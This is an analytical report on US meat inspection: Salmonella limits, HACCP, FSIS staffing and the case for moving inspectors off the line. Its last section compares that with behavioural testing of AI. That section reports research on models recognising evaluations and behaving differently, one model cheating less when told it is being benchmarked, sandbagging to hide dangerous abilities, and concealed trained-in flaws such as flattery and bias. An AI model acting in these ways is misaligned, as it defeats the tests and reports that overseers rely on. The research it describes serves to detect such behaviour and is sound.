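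Three failures were very unlikely to be bad luck, so the tests had probably measured the contamination correctly, but they could not show where it came from. This is a limit of testing only the finished product, and it matters most for a grinder, which has no reliable way to kill bacteria in raw meat.

The court's reading of the law still left a gap in protection. A grinder can choose its suppliers and test what they send, as some plants in the GAO survey already did. If it has no duty to keep contaminated meat out, it has less reason to pay for cleaner meat. FSIS kept testing after the ruling, but a failure became mainly a reason to examine a plant more closely.

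### The proposal of 2024

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to make some *Salmonella* on raw poultry illegal. Chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey would be adulterated if they contained both at least 10 CFU of *Salmonella* per gram or millilitre and any trace of certain serotypes, which are varieties of *Salmonella* that differ in how likely they are to make people ill. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* wrongly described these conditions as alternatives, which would have made the rule much stricter.

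The proposal would have addressed some weaknesses of the older standards by distinguishing heavy contamination from light, and dangerous serotypes from milder ones. In 1987 the Academy thought it was too early to set limits on raw poultry because data were lacking, but by 2024 FSIS had two years of counts.

The limit would have affected few whole chickens. In the 2022 samples, 5 percent of chilled birds had *Salmonella*. Among the positive birds in which FSIS counted the bacteria, about 16 percent had at least 10 CFU per millilitre. If those birds were typical of all positive birds, 0.8 percent of chilled birds would have reached that level, before considering serotypes. FSIS would have been trying to stop a small number of heavily contaminated products rather than eliminate *Salmonella* from chicken.

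The proposal also addressed where bacteria come from. According to FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025), every slaughter plant would have had to take paired samples, when workers rehang the birds after plucking and again after chilling. High counts at both points would suggest that the plant was receiving or spreading a lot of bacteria early on and failing to remove them. Low counts at the first point and high counts at the second would suggest that the plant was contaminating the birds itself. FSIS considered setting a limit for flocks arriving at the plant, but decided that research did not yet support one.

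FSIS received 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the rest came from organised campaigns. Commenters disagreed about the agency's legal authority, the levels and serotypes it had chosen, the science behind them and the cost to small growers and processors. FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025, saying that it still wanted to reduce illness from *Salmonella* but that the comments had raised issues it needed to consider further.

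The National Chicken Council, a trade association, welcomed the decision. It considered the proposal legally unsound and based on misinterpretations of the science, according to The National Provisioner's *USDA FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella rule for raw poultry* (2025).

### Stuffed chicken and false alarms

FSIS had also adopted a limit of 1 CFU per gram in 2024 for one product, raw stuffed and breaded chicken. It often looks cooked, and the pictures on the packet can lead people to undercook it. USDA has delayed enforcing the limit.

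In June 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Reports told USDA that the delay was unfounded, as Beach reported in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing for chicken*. The group asked for information about test methods that USDA had approved but now considered unsatisfactory. USDA objected that the methods gave too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026).

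False positives matter most when few batches exceed the limit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 do. A test that detects 9 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 produces about 20 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its positive results are wrong. A company that had to discard every batch that tested positive would have good reason to complain.

USDA's concern is plausible, since FSIS's method of counting *Salmonella* in poultry rinses also overcounted at a low level. But nobody outside the department can judge how serious the problem is for stuffed chicken without the data, which FSIS was still reviewing at the end of June, according to OFW Law's *June Food and Agriculture Regulatory Recap* (2026). A second test that works differently might remove many false alarms, though it would cost more and take longer.

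### *Salmonella* policy in late 2026

FSIS restarted its work on *Salmonella* with a public meeting in January 2026. On 26 June it announced a voluntary pilot project for raw poultry plants. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), a plant can take part either by measuring *Salmonella* at many points along the line, which FSIS calls biomapping, or by adding a critical control point that the plant has shown to control *Salmonella*. Plants can also ask to take fewer of the routine samples required before and after chilling.

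Biomapping could show where a plant is adding or removing bacteria, much like the paired samples in the withdrawn proposal. Unlike that sampling, biomapping is voluntary, and the plants with the worst results have the least reason to do it. Marler complained in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the pilot "measures. It does not decide."

The pilot is part of a broader FSIS plan called *Salmonella* SAFE, which focuses on counting the bacteria and on the most dangerous serotypes. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* described the plan in August. FSIS had not yet turned it into enforceable limits. Raw chicken in general could still be sold with *Salmonella* on it, and the standards announced in 2016 still applied.

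FSIS is also offering plants in the pilot a compliance window as short as 13 weeks, instead of 52. The results would then reflect a plant's improvement or decline sooner, but each judgement would be less reliable unless FSIS samples more often. At one sample a week, a plant could have only one positive among its 13 results without exceeding 9.8 percent. A plant with *Salmonella* on 20 percent of its birds would pass 23 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when FSIS has 51 samples. A plant with *Salmonella* on 5 percent of its birds would fail 14 percent of the time instead of 4 percent.

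Even a well-designed sampling plan depends on ordinary record-keeping. In 2025, FSIS discovered that data from more than 4,000 samples from that June and July had never reached its inspection database. About 1,100 of the samples came from routine poultry testing. FSIS acknowledged in its *Constituent Update* (2026) of 13 February that the missing data had made its published results less accurate, and it had to issue corrected results for August and September.

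## Does the finding justify a smaller role for government inspectors?

Company controls and laboratory tests can deal with bacteria that inspectors cannot see. Reformers have drawn four conclusions from this, often all at once:

- The government should require controls aimed at pathogens.
- Companies should be responsible for those controls.
- Government inspectors should move from the slaughter line to checking processes and records.
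- The government should employ fewer inspectors.

The finding does not by itself justify a smaller role for government inspectors. Inspectors cannot see, feel or smell bacteria such as Salmonella, which is a good reason to add laboratory tests. How large a role inspectors should keep also depends on the risk from problems they can detect, such as abscesses and visible fecal contamination.

### What each conclusion needs

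There is good evidence that pathogens in meat cause a lot of illness and that plants can reduce them at a reasonable cost, so requiring controls makes sense. Even on raw chicken, FSIS found *Salmonella* on far fewer birds after chilling than after plucking. New controls take nothing away from inspectors, so the inspectors' union and the meat companies could both support them.

Making companies responsible also assumes that they are able and willing to do the work. They are the most able, because they own the machines, choose the suppliers and train the workers. Their willingness is less certain, because people who fall ill rarely know which company's meat made them sick. So the government also has to be able to discover failures and make them expensive for the company.

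Moving inspectors off the line requires a comparison. Let *L* be the good an inspector does in an hour on the line, *S* the part of it that a company employee would still do after taking over, and *V* the good the inspector does in an hour of checking the process instead. Then

gain from moving the inspector for an hour = *V* − (*L* − *S*)

The failure of the senses shows that *L* includes little direct detection of bacteria, but it gives no information about *V* or *S*. *L* also includes finding tuberculosis in cattle and keeping tumours out of chicken. Both may matter to farmers and shoppers even if they prevent no food poisoning.

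The case for employing fewer inspectors depends on the government having no other work for them that is worth their wages. This conflicts with the best argument for moving them to other tasks, which is that valuable checks are going undone. A government short of money may still cut inspectors' jobs, but the invisibility of *Salmonella* is not a reason to do so.

### The best case for moving inspectors

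In the mid-2000s, chicken plants had about six government inspectors on the line for every one elsewhere in the plant. A line inspector examined about 35 birds a minute and could remove a diseased one. An inspector away from the line could find that a machine was tearing intestines and have the plant repair it, which would affect every bird that followed. With a fixed number of staff, FSIS could do more inspection away from the line only by doing less on it.

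The broadest support for such a change came from the Meat and Poultry Dialogue Group, whose members included companies, consumer advocates, scientists and a labor union. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit organisation, and Cargill, a large meat company, brought the group together. It met from April 2015 to the end of 2016 and set out its proposals in *Recommendations to Modernize the Meat and Poultry Oversight System*.

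The group argued that line inspection had once matched the risks. Around 1900 the main dangers from meat were tuberculosis, brucellosis and trichinellosis, which it said inspectors could readily detect with their senses. It was wrong about trichinellosis, because inspectors needed a microscope to find the worm, but the general point is sound. Those diseases have become rare in American meat, and other bacteria have replaced them as the main danger.

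It asked Congress to create two kinds of slaughter inspector. "Gatekeepers" would be veterinarians or staff working under them. They would examine live animals, study information from the farm and inspect carcasses only where necessary, for instance when an animal looked suspect. "Plant inspectors" would check whether the slaughterhouse was controlling contamination. The amount of inspection would depend on the species, how farmers had raised the animals and the plant's record.

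This proposal is stronger than a call for less inspection because it keeps government staff to watch for animal disease and gives the others specific work. But the Meat and Poultry Dialogue Group agreed on its recommendations only as a package, which included legal protection for employees who report violations and pathogen limits based on the risk to health. FSIS would also have to approve companies' testing plans before letting them do some of the tests that verify safety. A government that moved its inspectors without adopting the safeguards could not claim the group's support.

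### FSIS's 2008 risk assessment

FSIS (2008) had already published a risk assessment of how a planned inspection system for young chickens might affect *Salmonella*. Under the new system, company employees would sort the birds and remove defective ones. Government inspectors would still look at every carcass afterwards, but more of them would work away from the line.

The data came from 154 plants between 2003 and 2005. For each month, FSIS matched a plant's *Salmonella* results with the checks its inspectors had done, missed or recorded as violations. This gave 2,395 monthly observations, about 16 per plant. FSIS used the 2005 numbers of inspectors on and off the line for all three years.

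A plant might have only a few samples in a month, so FSIS treated its true rate of contamination as uncertain. If 3 of 11 samples were positive, the model drew the rate from a range of likely values with an average of (3 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2), or 31 percent. It then related the rate, *P*, to 34 facts about the plant and the month:

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>34</sub>*x*<sub>34</sub>

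Each *x* is one of the facts, such as the season, the plant's output, the number of line inspectors or the number of sanitation checks. Each *b* measures how strongly that fact goes with more or less *Salmonella* when the others stay the same. FSIS estimated the equation 20,000 times, each on a new random draw from the observations, to see how much the estimates varied. It then changed one kind of check at a time while keeping everything else at its average.

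To convert contamination into illness, FSIS started from an estimate that *Salmonella* on young chickens made about 420,000 Americans ill each year, and assumed that illness would fall in proportion:

illnesses avoided = 420,000 × (1 − new rate ÷ old rate)

The average rate was 14 percent. With 50 percent more unscheduled sampling, it was 13.3 percent. The formula gives 21,000 illnesses avoided, close to the 19,780 in the full simulation. FSIS reported six such results:

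| Change in a year | *Salmonella* rate (from 14%) | Average fall in illnesses | Simulations showing a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more unscheduled sampling | 13.3% | 19,780 | over 95% |
| 50% more unscheduled sanitation checks | 13.7% | 7,573 | over 95% |
| 75% fewer missed sanitation checks | 13.7% | 8,592 | over 95% |
| 75% fewer missed sampling tasks | 13.8% | 5,482 | about 85% |
| 75% fewer missed HACCP checks | 13.9% | 2,060 | over 70% |
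| 75% fewer sanitation violations | not given | 2,321 | over 65% |

The figure of 8,592 comes from the report's summary. The body gives 19,594 for the same change, but a fall from 14 to 13.7 percent implies about 9,000, so the summary is probably right.

FSIS also reported that plants with more inspectors working off the line had less *Salmonella*. The agency concluded that it could move some line inspectors to other duties without harm, and that illness would probably fall or stay the same.

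### What the assessment left out

Each scenario adds checks, or reduces missed checks or violations, while keeping the number of line inspectors at its average. This is closer to hiring extra inspectors than to moving existing ones off the line. FSIS estimated *V* in the earlier equation but left out *L* − *S*.

Its estimate of *V* is also shaky. FSIS warned that its figures were "not predictions per se, but rather, associations", and some of the associations cannot plausibly be causal. Plants with 50 percent more unscheduled security checks, which look for things like tampering, had a *Salmonella* rate of 14.2 percent instead of 14. These checks do not contaminate chickens, so the higher rate must be due to chance or some other difference between the plants or months. The same could be true of the favourable results. FSIS listed several possible influences that it had not included, such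 as whether buildings were more than 20 years old and the share of employees with quality assurance training.

The largest benefit came from sampling, but extra samples help only if the plant responds to them, and the response may be temporary. In 2012 FSIS warned its staff that plants might be using more antimicrobials while inspectors took *Salmonella* samples and then going back to normal, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, a 2015 review. If plants were already doing this in 2003–2005, frequent sampling would be associated with low test results even if the chicken was no cleaner for the rest of the year.

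The simulations probably overstate how certain the results are. They treat 16 months at one plant as 16 separate plants, although a plant with old equipment in March usually still has it in April. FSIS also tested about 20 changes and estimated the effect on illness for only six. If none of the 20 had any effect, about one would probably still show a fall in 95 percent of simulations by chance. Three did, which is weak evidence of a real effect.

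The proposal would also have removed the limit on line speed, a step the assessment did not examine. FSIS produced another risk assessment for a revised proposal in 2012. Consumer groups pointed out that even by FSIS's own estimates, the revised proposal would do little about *Salmonella* and have an "ambiguous" effect on *Campylobacter*.

Pilot plants offered a more direct test. *Traditional versus hazard analysis and critical control point-based inspection* (2001) reported that the first eight volunteer chicken plants did as well under the new system as before, and in some ways better. But GAO objected that volunteers could not represent the whole industry.

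FSIS therefore had weak evidence that extra checks reduce *Salmonella*, and the assessment gave it almost no evidence about the effect of having fewer inspectors on the line. Because birds can carry *Salmonella* without looking sick, cutting line inspectors is unlikely to mean many more contaminated birds. It was reasonable to move inspectors off the line in plants that kill young, healthy chickens, but FSIS presented this uncertain judgment as a finding.

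### Companies checking themselves

The inspectors' union and the main consumer groups objected to leaving the checks to people whose employer loses money whenever they reject meat. They did not claim that inspectors could see bacteria.

Nestor and Hauter (2000), in *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat?*, described what can happen to such people. Felicia Nestor worked for the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower defense group unconnected with GAO, and Wenonah Hauter worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group. In one of their examples, a Virginia poultry company fired a quality control employee it suspected of telling government inspectors about contamination. In 1999 the state's supreme court ruled that she had no protection, because either side could end the employment at will. A federal inspector who angers the same company is legally protected against reprisals and does not depend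 on the company for a salary.

A company can also weaken its controls before any employee has to report anything. Under HACCP, the plant decides which hazards are reasonably likely, and it needs critical control points only for those. The Consumer Federation of America found that such decisions contributed to several outbreaks. ConAgra had assumed that *E. coli* O157:H7 was unlikely in its ground beef, and Foster Farms had decided the same about *Salmonella* in its chicken. When FSIS tested Foster Farms products during an outbreak that made 634 people ill, nearly a quarter of the samples were positive.

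Reformers can reply that the government does not need to trust a company if it measures the company's results. The company's own trimmers have always worked beside the inspector, so the conflict of interest is not new. The Dialogue Group wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside review of HACCP plans, which would both reduce that conflict.

This answer is good when a bad result costs the company money. *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef does, but *Salmonella* on a whole chicken usually doesn't. The answer is therefore weakest for chicken, where FSIS has gone furthest in handing work to companies.

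Government inspectors do not solve the problem of weak penalties either. Those at pig plants were independent enough to record violations, but their agency, FSIS, seldom went further. USDA's Inspector General found that between 2008 and 2011 FSIS wrote 44,128 noncompliance records at 616 pig plants and suspended only 28 of the plants.

### What 451 inspectors reported

Nestor and Hauter's main evidence was a survey by the Government Accountability Project. In mid-1999 the Project sent a 114-question survey to about 2,340 of the roughly 3,850 inspectors trained in HACCP. It received 550 replies and excluded 99 from people who lacked the training or had not worked in a HACCP plant. The remaining 451 were 19 percent of the inspectors it had asked.

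| What inspectors reported | Number | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees had secretly asked them for help | 376 of 432 | 87% |
| They could not enforce the law as well as before HACCP | 344 of 426 | 81% |
| They had suspected false company records but could not act | 219 of 277 | 79% |
| They had let contamination pass that they would once have acted on | 210 of 327 | 64% |
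| They supported HACCP as an addition to continuous inspection | 342 of 415 | 82% |
| They would support HACCP as a substitute for it | 34 of 423 | 8% |

Many inspectors also doubted that company records were complete. When asked in the survey how often these records mentioned contamination they had seen, 144 of 379 inspectors answered "never" or "less than 25% of the time", and only 32 answered "100%".

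The survey was biased in several ways. The Project based the questions on complaints from whistleblowers and distributed the survey through the union. Its cover letter asked inspectors to help show the public "what HACCP has meant on the frontlines", and some union officials urged them to reply to show how important their jobs were. Inspectors with little time were told to answer about whatever concerned them most, so those without a complaint could easily skip a question. The response also varied by region, from 39 of 57 inspectors in the Southwest to 16 of 450 in the mid-Atlantic states.

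The percentages therefore cannot be applied to inspectors in general, but the raw numbers set a minimum. Even if none of the inspectors who did not answer had suspicions about company records, the 219 who reported suspicions would be 9 percent of everyone the Project asked. This shows that the problem was not confined to a few plants, although the suspicions do not prove that records were false.

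Nestor and Hauter also cite an audit that USDA's Inspector General published in June 2000. Auditors visited 15 plants and found at least one incomplete HACCP plan at 14 of them. Inspectors told the auditors that some plants kept the number of critical control points low to limit what FSIS could check. The Inspector General concluded that FSIS had reduced its oversight "beyond what was prudent and necessary".

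The same audit supports one of the reformers' arguments. Some company officials seemed to wait for inspectors to point out problems before fixing them. FSIS had hoped HACCP would end this habit, but assigning responsibility in writing had not been enough.

Neither the survey nor the audit tested what happens when inspectors leave the slaughter line. The survey was mainly about processing plants, where inspectors had never examined every item. It is better evidence that FSIS took too much authority away from its inspectors than that it had too few inspectors.

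### Records and direct observation

The inspectors' most practical complaint was being told to "let the system work". Before HACCP, an inspector who saw dirty meat could have it removed at once. Under HACCP, the inspector had to wait until the meat had passed all the company's critical control points, and then check whether the company had caught the problem. At one large plant this meant going into a warehouse with more than 40,000 boxes of sealed meat and guessing which ones to open.

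Records can cover times when no inspector is present. A continuous temperature record, for example, shows whether a cooler failed overnight. But a record is only as reliable as the person or instrument that made it, so an inspector needs to compare it with measurements the company did not choose. Since the first years of HACCP, FSIS has required at least one critical control point for each hazard the plant identifies, and told its inspectors that they may see any record that bears on safety. These changes answer part of the complaint about limited access, but they do not explain why an inspector should leave visible contamination alone, which nothing about bacteria requires.

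### Someone who can stop the line

An inspector's presence can also be useful even if sight, touch and smell are poor ways to find disease. *Meat and Poultry Inspection Issues* (Becker, 2005), a briefing for Congress, explains that an inspector can halt operations at an insanitary plant by refusing to inspect. This power works even when the inspector and the manager disagree about the science.

Reformers can answer that an inspector who walks around the plant can have the same power. What the plant loses is constant observation. Suppose a machine tears intestines for 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and an inspector examines a few birds for faeces at random times. In the mid-2000s, inspectors made two such checks per line per shift in many ordinary plants and about eight in the pilot plants. Ignoring the time each check takes, the chance that at least one falls within those 30 minutes is

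1 − (15 ÷ 16)<sup>2</sup> = 12 percent with two checks

1 − (15 ÷ 16)<sup>8</sup> = 40 percent with eight

A line inspector would be there for the whole half-hour and see many of the soiled birds, though with less than two seconds to look at each. More frequent checks would reduce the gap in coverage but not eliminate it. One inspector at the end of the line would eliminate most of it and leave several others free to work elsewhere. The argument about independence therefore justifies keeping an inspector at the line, but not necessarily as many as traditional inspection uses.

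GAO supported the principle of moving inspectors but found the evidence for FSIS's version inadequate. It had long favoured HACCP and risk-based inspection, but when FSIS piloted company sorting, GAO criticised it for not requiring plants to train the employees who took over the sorting. In 2013 GAO also objected that FSIS had based its case for new poultry rules on data from two two-year periods instead of all the pilot data.

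### Keeping the inspectors and testing as well

Many consumer groups wanted both inspectors and HACCP. In 1995 they supported HACCP but asked for more government control over it. They wanted FSIS to approve each plan before a plant used it, and they wanted both companies and the government to test for pathogens. They also wanted compulsory antimicrobial treatment and chilling times, which FSIS had proposed and then dropped. Most of the inspectors who answered the 1999 survey wanted something similar.

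Keeping line inspectors where they are while the new controls deal with bacteria avoids the riskiest inference in the argument, because nobody has to estimate how much illness the inspectors prevent.

A country could easily pay for both HACCP and government inspection. USDA economists estimated that HACCP raised plants' production costs by about 1.1 percent, or 0.4 cents for a pound of poultry and 1.2 cents for a pound of beef. The Dialogue Group put federal spending on inspection at $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each American. Reformers would still be right to ask whether the same money would prevent more illness if FSIS spent it on farms or on more tests.

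Ground beef is the closest thing to a trial of combining bacterial testing with traditional inspection. When FSIS banned *E. coli* O157:H7 in raw ground beef and began testing for it, inspectors kept examining cattle carcasses as before. The Consumer Federation of America thought the ban and the testing had probably helped reduce contamination. The government could therefore act on invisible bacteria without removing anyone from the line, though this case doesn't show how much the line inspectors contributed.

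The record for meat as a whole is less encouraging. US health officials partly credited the 1996 rule with a fall in several foodborne infections by 2001, but the Consumer Federation found little progress after that. It blamed inadequate company plans, repeated violations without consequences and FSIS's lack of clear power to enforce its *Salmonella* limits. Changing the number of inspectors would not by itself have corrected any of these problems.

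### Inspectors' duties in late 2026

The law still requires post-mortem inspection of every carcass. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that inspectors could not meet this requirement by watching company employees examine the carcasses, but the courts later allowed revised pilot programs in which an inspector looked at each one.

FSIS built its 2014 poultry rule on those pilots. Plants that slaughter young chickens and turkeys can choose a system in which company employees sort the birds first and one government inspector remains on each line. Other FSIS staff check sanitation, review HACCP records and take samples. Plants that have not switched keep traditional inspection. In processing plants, inspectors still combine visual checks with records and tests, and the planned *Listeria* swabs will add to the testing.

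In late August 2026, President Trump promised to let ranchers and farmers themselves process what they produce. Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, warned that slaughter on farms would bring back the *E. coli* cases from hamburgers that had once made up 95 percent of his legal practice. He credited federal inspection with ending them. The ban on contaminated ground beef and the testing that enforced it probably did more to end them than examining carcasses did, but those controls might not cover meat that bypassed federal inspection.

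Meanwhile, FSIS lost 786 employees in important inspection and veterinary jobs between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk* (Zaks, 2026). That is about a tenth of the 7,800 inspectors the Dialogue Group counted a decade earlier, if the two figures cover similar jobs. Because the law protects carcass inspection, a shortage is likely to affect other duties most, as it did when FSIS moved inspectors from processing to slaughter in the years before 1994. FSIS could end up with fewer inspectors and a larger share of them on the line, the opposite of what the scientific argument supported.

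## How far does the comparison with behaviour-only testing of AI hold?

An AI model can behave well in every test and still have a flaw that the tests do not reveal, just as a chicken can look healthy and carry *Salmonella*. The model might, for example, mislead only certain users or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills.

Most of the models in this debate are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers and outside testers judge them mainly by behavioural evaluation, which means giving a model tasks and looking at its answers and actions. They can also examine the model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or study how its developer trained it. People who want more of these other checks argue, much as the critics of sensory inspection did, that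 if a danger doesn't show on the outside, testers should look inside or check the process that made the product.

AI safety researchers often borrow ideas from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, lists audits, inspections and standardised records among the tools that AI could take from fields such as nuclear safety and biosafety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an engineering method for finding control decisions that could become unsafe. Like HACCP, the method starts from hazards and identifies where someone can control them. Meat inspection does not seem to be an established comparison in this field, so one has to judge from the evidence how well it fits.

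### Models that recognise a test

*Salmonella* is equally present on a chicken whether or not anyone is looking. A model's behaviour may depend on whether it recognises a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to probe behaviour. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen evaluation record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

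This shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked to, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not reflect how a company's customers use its models. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers often look for such mentions in a model's written reasoning, but Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a result that shows how misleading this can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5:

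| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. This is the closest parallel in the AI evidence to the healthy carrier, because the newer model was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often.

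*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one advanced model was safe, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour on safety tasks, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. They also cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added statements about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

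Two findings from November 2026 concern Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The two models share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For Mythos 5.2's system card, the safety report published with the model, an AI investigator read the model's internals during simulated conversations and tasks. Another AI system scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites these figures and objects that the card gives little information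 about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the test results make the model look safer than it is. The 43 percent figure also depends on tools for reading internals, which may be inaccurate.

The other finding does give a direction. Peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tested models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a behavioural benchmark. The line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Peralice called the work very tentative and had picked the case most likely to show a change, so the result is evidence that the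 effect exists, not that it is common.

Recognition weakens the mathematics of sampling. A few hundred chickens can reveal a problem in a plant because the birds that nobody tests are like the ones in the sample. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks, but recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those. The chance that *n* independent tests reveal the fault is then

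1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *a*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If the model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, the results are:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that 299 tests reveal the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 90% | 26% | 2,995 |
| All | 0% | no number is enough |

Running more tests can make up for partial recognition but not for complete recognition. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7 percent of the runs that it had every reason to treat as a test, so about 42 such runs would probably have caught it at least once. They would have revealed the problem but made it look about a fifth as common. Tests can also overstate a problem, since Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse when it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

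A model that recognises a test is more like a meat company than a bacterium or a chicken. FSIS suspected that some plants used more antimicrobials on sampling days, and it can respond by sampling without warning. AI testers can try to make tests look like ordinary use, or monitor models in real use, but a model has only the text and files it is given to judge by, and small oddities in them may reveal the test.

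### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour.

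The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. Tools that automatically tried many varied prompts raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. These methods are all behavioural because they use only what the audited model writes.

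Tools for reading or altering a model's internals did less well than the best prompting tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, while the best prompting tool reached 86.6 percent. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, these tools made the auditor perform slightly worse. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent because it led models to report faults they did not have.

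Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages obscure. Through conversation alone, the auditor detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to give in to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. In one group, it detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, in 8 with one tool that reads internals and 14 with another, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

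The comparison with meat fits badly here because an auditor who asks a model better questions finds more, whereas inspectors cannot feel *Salmonella* on a chicken however skilfully they handle it. The result does not show that a model's internals contain little useful information, though, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. When one tool pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the flaw, the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

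Human auditors had a harder time with a different flaw, sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests than they could have, and three were sound but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

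The auditors had 160 hours of working time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple formulas for detecting a pattern in a model's internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In a further 80 hours they could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Five models are too few to measure a success rate, since someone tossing a coin would get one or none right 19 percent of the time. The results also don't show how much access to internals helps, because the auditors had it from the start. Probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms about sound ones.

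The two studies differ partly because they concern different flaws. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, as a tumour shows on a carcass, so auditors find more of it when they look more. A model that hides a skill well gives the same answers as a model that lacks it, so auditors who see only the answers have little to go on. Meat inspectors have the same problem with *Salmonella* in a healthy bird.

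Taylor and colleagues also found a method that is closer to HACCP than to inspection. When they trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, its full ability returned every time. This training couldn't reliably identify sandbagging, because it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. But it removed the problem without anyone needing to know which models had it, as cooking kills *Salmonella* in a chicken that nobody has tested. The researchers warned that their artificial models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities to serve its own aims. The method also deals only with hidden abilities, and no known step in training an AI model removes hidden aims as reliably as heat kills bacteria.

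### No laboratory test for hidden aims

A laboratory can check a test for *Salmonella* by adding a known number of cells to a sample, as FSIS did with its counting method. To check a test for misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's developer did not intend, researchers would need models that they already knew to be aligned or misaligned.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to make such a reference for a simpler question, whether a model has silently recognised a test. They trained an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as an evaluation, and to say nothing about evaluations in its reasoning. They then used three kinds of tool to predict from the model's internals, before the symbol appeared, whether it would appear. A score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect:

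| Kind of tool | How it works | Best typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Looks for one pattern in the internals | 66 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates the internals into likely words | 72 |
| Activation Oracle | Uses a second model to answer questions about the internals | 63 |

None of the three tools was reliable, and on one of the four sets of prompts all three were close to guessing. Even these scores overstate how well the tools work, because they are the best results from many versions of each tool, tried at several points in the text.

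The symbol is itself an imperfect reference. It appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam but in only 5 percent of answers to a set of harmful requests, although the original model's output had often included remarks that such requests might be tests. It therefore tracks exam format better than suspicion about someone's motives. But it was not just a reaction to format, because it almost disappeared when the model was told in its instructions that the exchange was not an evaluation.

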